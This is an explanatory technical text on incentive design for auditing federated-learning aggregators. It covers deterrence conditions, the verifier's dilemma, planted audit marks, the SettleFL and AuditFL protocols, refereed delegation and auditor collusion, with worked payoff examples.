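A check deters a rational aggregator only if the expected loss from cheating exceeds the expected gain. This depends on the chance of detection, the size of the penalty, and whether anyone has a reason to check.

### How often someone has to check

Suppose that cheating brings the aggregator a gain of $g$ if nobody notices. With probability $p$, an audit exposes the cheating, and the aggregator then loses the gain and pays a penalty $F$. Its expected payoff from cheating is $(1-p)g - pF$. Cheating is therefore no better than honesty if

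$$p \geq \frac{g}{g+F}$$

In the payment mechanism of Commey and colleagues, a dishonest aggregator can keep 10 by falsely claiming that a good update failed its test. With this gain of $g = 10$ and a penalty of 90, the detection probability $p$ needed to deter cheating is 10 percent. Without audits, $p$ is zero and any positive gain makes cheating profitable. Audits without a penalty would have to catch every case, because an aggregator that only has to return the money loses nothing by trying.

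A larger penalty can make up for fewer audits. To deter a gain of 10, the penalty must be at least 10 if audits expose half of all cheating, 90 if they expose a tenth, and 990 if they expose one case in a hundred. The designer also has to estimate the gain correctly. If cheating is worth 100 to the aggregator, a penalty of 90 deters it only if audits expose at least 53 percent of cases.

The random-audit formula in the previous section shows that an aggregator that keeps cheating will almost certainly be caught eventually. That is not enough to deter it if it keeps its earlier gains. With a detection probability of 5 percent per round, it cheats successfully 19 times on average before an audit catches it, so it gains 190 and then loses 90.

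False accusations weaken deterrence because an honest aggregator may also be penalized. In the example, if audits wrongly accuse an honest aggregator in 5 percent of rounds, the required detection probability rises from 10 to 14.5 percent.

The penalty could also be the loss of future work. Consider an aggregator that earns 3 per round and loses its contract if an audit catches it cheating. It stands to lose 90 with 30 rounds left but only 3 with one round left, at which point deterring a gain of 10 takes a detection probability of 77 percent. A deposit that the aggregator pays at the start and gets back at the end avoids this problem.

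### The verifier's dilemma

An auditor who checks an honest aggregator spends time and money only to confirm what everyone expected. Researchers call this problem the verifier's dilemma. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that it undermines a large class of audit schemes. The paper is about auditors who check the work of someone paid to train a model, but the argument also applies to an aggregator.

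The theorem applies when checking has a cost, honest work always passes, and auditors report only "success" or "failure". No payment rule then has a pure equilibrium in which the aggregator works honestly and the auditors check honestly.

Suppose, for contradiction, that such an equilibrium exists. The aggregator is honest, so every check ends in "success". An auditor who reports "success" without checking receives the same payment but saves the cost of the check. This auditor gains by changing only its own strategy, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

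A bounty for exposing cheating does not solve the problem, because auditors cannot collect it when the aggregator is honest. In a second theorem, Zhao and colleagues show that for any fixed bounty, auditors do best not to check at all once cheating is rare enough.

The table adds an auditor to the earlier example. A check costs the auditor 1 and always exposes cheating, and the bounty is 20. Each cell lists the aggregator's payoff, then the auditor's, excluding any fee the auditor earns regardless of its report.

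| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregator is honest | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Aggregator cheats | −90, 19 | 10, 0 |

As in the two-by-two game between an attacker and a defender, the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. The aggregator is indifferent between cheating and being honest when the auditor checks 10 percent of the time. If the aggregator cheats with probability $q$, a check earns the auditor $20q - 1$ on average, so the auditor is indifferent between checking and not checking when $q$ is 5 percent. In equilibrium, cheating therefore goes unnoticed in 4.5 percent of rounds.

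Raising the penalty alone slightly increases unnoticed cheating. With a penalty of 190, the auditor checks only 5 percent of the time, the aggregator still cheats in 5 percent of rounds, and 4.75 percent of rounds contain unnoticed cheating. A larger bounty works better. If the auditor receives the whole penalty of 90, the aggregator cheats in only 1.1 percent of rounds. The cheating rate cannot reach zero, because the auditor would then stop checking.

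Some systems allow some cheating. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) cites opML, a protocol for checking machine-learning calculations on a blockchain, which reaches only a mixed equilibrium with a constant rate of cheating.

Clients could instead hire an auditor under a contract that requires it to check 10 percent of rounds. The theorem does not rule this out, but the commitment problem would then apply to the auditor instead of the aggregator, because the clients would need evidence that the auditor had done the checks.

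### Planting something for auditors to find

The dilemma disappears if honest work contains details that an auditor can report only after checking it. In the scheme of Zhao and colleagues, the paid trainer divides the training into stages and secretly marks some of them. In each marked stage, it uses one of two alternative random seeds. The seed sets the order of the training examples, so marked stages still do useful training. Before the audit, the trainer seals a list of the marked stages and their seeds.

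Auditors repeat a random selection of stages and report which seed each one used. Suppose that a fifth of the stages carry a mark, repeating a stage costs 1, identifying a mark earns 10 and a wrong report costs 20. An auditor first tries the ordinary seed. If the result does not match, it tries one alternative, and if that fails too, it reports the other. An unmarked stage therefore costs 1 to check and a marked stage costs 2. If the trainer and the other auditors are honest, the average payoffs per stage are:

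| Auditor's strategy | Calculation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Checks honestly | 0.2 × 10 − 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Always reports the ordinary seed | 0.2 × (−20) | −4 |
| Always reports the same alternative seed | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−20) | −17 |

Honest checking now pays even if nobody ever cheats. (The published formula has a small slip that would put the average cost of checking at 1.1 instead of 1.2.)

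The scheme works less well when the trainer cheats. If a stage matches neither the ordinary seed nor the alternative that the auditor tries, the auditor assumes it used the remaining seed. Honest auditors therefore report a falsified stage as one type of mark or the other at random, and may pay the fine for disagreeing with the majority. In this example's worst case, honest checking is profitable only if the chance of cheating is below about 3.5 percent. The scheme can therefore keep cheating rare, but it may not reduce cheating that is already common.

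Zhao and colleagues tested the scheme on small image classifiers, with five auditors who each checked 50 of 1,000 stages. One auditor's work took 6.1 percent as long as the training, and the combined work of all five took about 30 percent as long.

An aggregator could use planted details in a similar way. For example, it could secretly choose one of three agreed test sets to score each update, and auditors would have to find out which one it had used. They would need access to the updates and the test sets.

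### Paying auditors for matching reports

Someone still has to decide which reports are correct. If no trusted party can do this, payments can be based on comparisons between auditors, much as Witt and colleagues compare clients. *It Takes Two* (Zhao and colleagues) combines such comparisons with planted marks.

In a simplified version, two auditors each receive 10 if they report the same mark, receive nothing if both report an unmarked stage, and pay a fine of 20 if they disagree. If one auditor is honest, the other has the same payoffs as in the table above, although nobody needs to know the right answer.

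However, two auditors who both report "unmarked" every time also have no reason to change. Each earns 0 without doing any work, and one that started checking would lose money because its reports would sometimes differ from the other's. If they agreed to report the same mark for every stage, each would earn 10 per stage.

Zhao and colleagues calculate payments that leave a margin between honest and dishonest strategies, so the scheme tolerates some malicious auditors and inaccurate estimates of how often cheating occurs. Their basic guarantee still assumes that the other auditors are honest. They show that honest checking is an equilibrium, but not that auditors will settle on it.

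### SettleFL: an aggregator that may falsify rewards

*SettleFL* (Liang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) makes the aggregator a player that may cheat when it pays clients. The aggregator can promise one set of rewards and record another, stop recording rewards, or withhold the final payout. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold and pay out money, enforces the rules.

In each round, the aggregator updates a table of every client's rewards, signs it and sends it to the clients. It puts only a short fingerprint of the table on the blockchain. Each client checks the table against the fingerprint and leaves if something is wrong, so it should lose at most one round's reward. Anyone can trigger the final payout, so the aggregator can't block it by doing nothing.

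The protocol has two versions. In Commit-and-Challenge, the contract accepts a fingerprint unless someone challenges it before a deadline. If someone does, the aggregator has to prove that the new table keeps all the rewards from earlier rounds. If it cannot, it loses its role and pays a penalty. A client that makes a false challenge loses a deposit. In Commit-with-Proof, the aggregator supplies this proof in every round, so there is no waiting period for challenges.

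Liang and colleagues argue that honesty is a Nash equilibrium if the penalty on the aggregator exceeds a client's cost of making a challenge. They illustrate this with the following payoffs:

| Player and action | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregator records correct rewards | 10 for the model + 4 bonus − 1 cost | 13 |
| Aggregator falsifies rewards | 10 for the model − 1 cost − 3 penalty | 6 |
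| Aggregator quits | −3 penalty | −3 |
| Client checks and challenges when justified | 2 reward + 3 bounty − 1 cost | 4 |
| Client makes a false challenge | 2 reward − 2 penalty − 1 cost | −1 |
| Client does not check | 2 reward | 2 |

The proof has two gaps. First, the model describes falsifying rewards as a way for the aggregator to make extra money, but its payoffs include no such gain. Second, the penalty of 3 is too small to deter cheating unless clients expose it often enough. If the aggregator gained 10 from unnoticed cheating, its payoff would be 19 without a challenge and 6 with one, so clients would have to expose it at least 46 percent of the time to make honesty the better choice.

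The other gap is the verifier's dilemma. The proof includes the bounty in an honest client's payoff even though the aggregator is honest and there is no cheating to expose. Without the bounty, a client that checks earns 2 minus the cost of checking, while a client that does not check earns 2. The published strategies are therefore not an equilibrium if checking costs anything.

The dilemma may matter less here than in an audit of a whole training run, because a client mainly has to check a signature and its own reward, which takes little work, and its own money is at stake. In Commit-with-Proof, the contract also checks automatically that earlier rewards have not changed, so no one has to choose to do that check.

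The system costs little to run. Liang and colleagues tested it on a public Ethereum test network with 800 clients and 50 rounds. At February 2026 prices, the total was \$4.00 for Commit-and-Challenge, including one challenge and the response, and \$5.54 for Commit-with-Proof. Paying the clients made up \$3.43 of each total. Creating a proof for a system of this size took 2.2 seconds on a graphics processor or 21 seconds with the fastest software for ordinary processors.

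Neither version of SettleFL checks whether a client deserved its reward. Both take the contribution scores as given, and the proofs show only that a new table preserves the old entries. An aggregator can therefore give a useful update a score of zero and still prove that it recorded the resulting reward correctly.

Liang and colleagues also leave out collusion between the aggregator and clients. An aggregator could give most of the rewards to an accomplice and share the money. The other clients would see low rewards, but there would be no grounds for the contract to reject the allocation.

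### AuditFL: public records of each round

To detect false scores, an auditor needs a record of the updates they refer to. In the system of Balla and Lalis (2026), in *AuditFL*, each client pays a deposit to reserve a place in the round. It then stores its update outside the blockchain and publishes a fingerprint of it. The aggregator retrieves the updates, scores and combines them, and publishes a fingerprint of the new model along with the scores. A contract divides the round's reward pool $R$ according to

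$$\text{pay}_j = R\,\frac{s_j^\gamma}{\sum_u s_u^\gamma}$$

where $s_j$ is the score of update $j$ and $\gamma$ is between 1 and 2. With a pool of 100 and scores of 3 and 1, the clients receive 75 and 25 if $\gamma = 1$, or 90 and 10 if $\gamma = 2$.

An auditor can retrieve the stored updates, combine them again under the published rule and compare the result with the fingerprint of the new model. It can also recalculate the payments from the scores, but whether it can check the scores themselves depends on what the aggregator has disclosed.

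In Balla and Lalis's example, a score is an update's improvement on the aggregator's validation data, multiplied by a capped measure of the client's sample size. Suppose the aggregator reports an improvement of 1 when the true figure is 3. An auditor with the same validation examples can detect this by running the old and new models on them. Without those examples, an auditor has the update and the formula but cannot calculate the improvement, so it can confirm only that the contract paid the right amount for the reported score. AuditFL therefore allows auditors to check scores only if the validation data are public or the aggregator has fixed an evaluation procedure that others can repeat.

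Clients lose their deposits if they reserve a place and then send no usable update, but Balla and Lalis describe no deposit for the aggregator. An aggregator that reports a false score may therefore leave public evidence without incurring a penalty. In the inspection condition, $p$ may be high while $F$ is zero, unless a contract or the aggregator's reputation imposes a penalty from outside the system.

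Anyone can join as a client, including the aggregator under another name. The aggregator could then give its own client the only positive score and take back the whole reward pool. It could also claim that it could not retrieve an honest client's update, and that client would lose its deposit. An auditor might later find the update in storage but could not be sure that it had been available before the deadline.

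With 200 clients and 12 rounds, the system needed 5,026 transactions and 144.9 mebibytes of storage outside the blockchain. The transactions used 829.7 million units of gas, a measure of the work a blockchain has to do. Balla and Lalis ran this test on a local chain and did not convert the gas into money. At the prices Liang and colleagues used, it would cost about \$121, or 5 cents per client per round. SettleFL costs about 0.01 cents per client per round because the aggregator records one fingerprint for all clients, but an auditor cannot use those records to check how the aggregator treated each update.

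The audit records did not change the accuracy of the trained model. In other tests, up to half of the clients dropped out or sent unusable updates, and training still finished with almost the same accuracy. None of the tests included an aggregator that lied about scores.

### Two parties that check each other

Clients can also use refereed delegation, in which they hire two servers to do the same calculation and examine it only if the answers differ. The referee can be much less powerful than the servers because it does not have to repeat the whole calculation.

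Suppose the updates are 3, 5, 4 and 6. An honest server reports the running totals 3, 8, 12 and 18, while a dishonest one reports 3, 8, 13 and 19. The totals first differ at the third step, so the referee adds 8 and 4, gets 12 and knows which server lied.

For long calculations, each server also sends a fingerprint of its complete record. The referee finds the first difference by repeatedly halving the disputed part of the record. With a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds of questions. The servers must start from the same updates, so the method needs a record of what clients sent. If clients mask their updates with secure aggregation, the second server can add up the same masked messages without learning any individual update.

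Earlier schemes assumed that at least one server was honest. In *Outsourcing Computation*, Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) design payments for two profit-maximising servers. If the servers' answers match, each receives its costs plus a small profit. If they differ, the winner of the dispute receives much more and the loser receives nothing.

For example, suppose the calculation costs 10 and the normal payment is 12. Ignoring the small cost of a dispute, their formula sets the winner's payment at 24. The table gives one server's profit when the two have discussed sending the same false answer:

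| | Other server is honest | Other server sends the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 14 |
| Sends the false answer | 0 | 12 |

The servers would jointly earn the most if both sent the false answer, which pays each of them 12 for no work. But each could then earn 14 by doing the calculation and exposing the other. Honesty is the better choice whatever the other server does. Kong and colleagues prove that, in the full game, the servers calculate the correct answer in every Nash equilibrium. The referee avoids the verifier's dilemma because, at equilibrium, it only has to compare two answers.

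The proof assumes that the servers can talk to each other but cannot make binding side agreements. In the example, a server gains only 2 more by breaking the agreement to lie than by keeping it, so an enforceable promise to pay a fine of 3 for exposing the other would sustain the lie. A company that owns both servers needs no such promise. It collects 24 for a false answer, compared with a profit of 4 for honest work.

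Duplicating every calculation doubles the work. When there are many separate tasks, Kong and colleagues suggest giving most of them to a single server and duplicating only a few, which reduces the extra work by almost half. Neither server must be able to tell which of its tasks the other also has.

### Settling disputes about scores

A client that disputes its score is a natural opponent for the aggregator, because the client wants a high score and the aggregator may want to pay less. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) extends refereed delegation to judging which of two models is better. In a dispute about a score, the two models could be the shared model with and without the client's update.

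In the simplest protocol, the referee picks random test examples and asks both parties for the correct answers and the two models' predictions. If the parties disagree about any value, the referee checks one disputed value itself and then relies on the party that was right about it. This is useful when finding the correct answer is expensive, for example because it takes a laboratory experiment.

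The simple protocol can pick the wrong model if the two are almost equally good. Canetti and colleagues also give a protocol that detects much smaller differences, but in general the parties' computation grows exponentially with the size of the inputs.

The guarantees assume that one party follows the protocol. Canetti and colleagues note that such protocols often seem to work when both parties are strategic and want opposite outcomes, but do not prove this. A client that colludes with the aggregator does not want the opposite outcome, so the referee could accept a false score they both agree on.

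### Auditors who side with the aggregator

An auditor that discovers cheating can report it or accept a bribe to stay silent. In the example with a gain of 10, a penalty of 90 and a bounty of 20, a report makes the aggregator lose the gain and pay the penalty, a total loss of 100. The auditor gives up only the bounty of 20 by staying silent. Any bribe between 20 and 100 therefore leaves both better off than a report would.

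Raising the penalty also raises the bribe the aggregator is willing to pay the auditor to stay silent. If the penalty is 90 and the aggregator gains 10 by cheating, a bribe between 90 and 100 benefits both, even when the auditor would receive the entire penalty as a bounty for reporting. A bounty funded only by the penalty can never rule out bribery, because an aggregator that is reported loses its gain as well as the penalty.

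A second auditor can make it risky for the first to stay silent. Suppose the second auditor exposes the cheating half the time, and the first then pays a fine. The bribe is now worth only 50 to the aggregator, since it works half the time. By staying silent, the first auditor gives up 20 and pays the fine half the time, so with a fine of at least 60, no bribe benefits both of them. This works only if the aggregator cannot bribe the second auditor as well.

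Zhao and colleagues calculate how collusion affects their panel of five auditors, which needs three matching votes to reach a decision. The table gives the chance that the panel exposes a falsified stage when it checks that stage. The last column applies the inspection condition to a gain of 10.

| Auditors who collude | Chance of exposure | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 10 |
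| 1 | 5/16 | 22 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 70 |
| 3 | 0 | None is large enough |

If one or two auditors collude, the panel can compensate by checking more stages. If three collude, they control the result and can approve falsified work. They can also overrule an honest trainer's sealed list and collect rewards for marks that do not exist. An honest aggregator facing such a panel could lose its deposit, so both the clients and the aggregator have an interest in who appoints the auditors.
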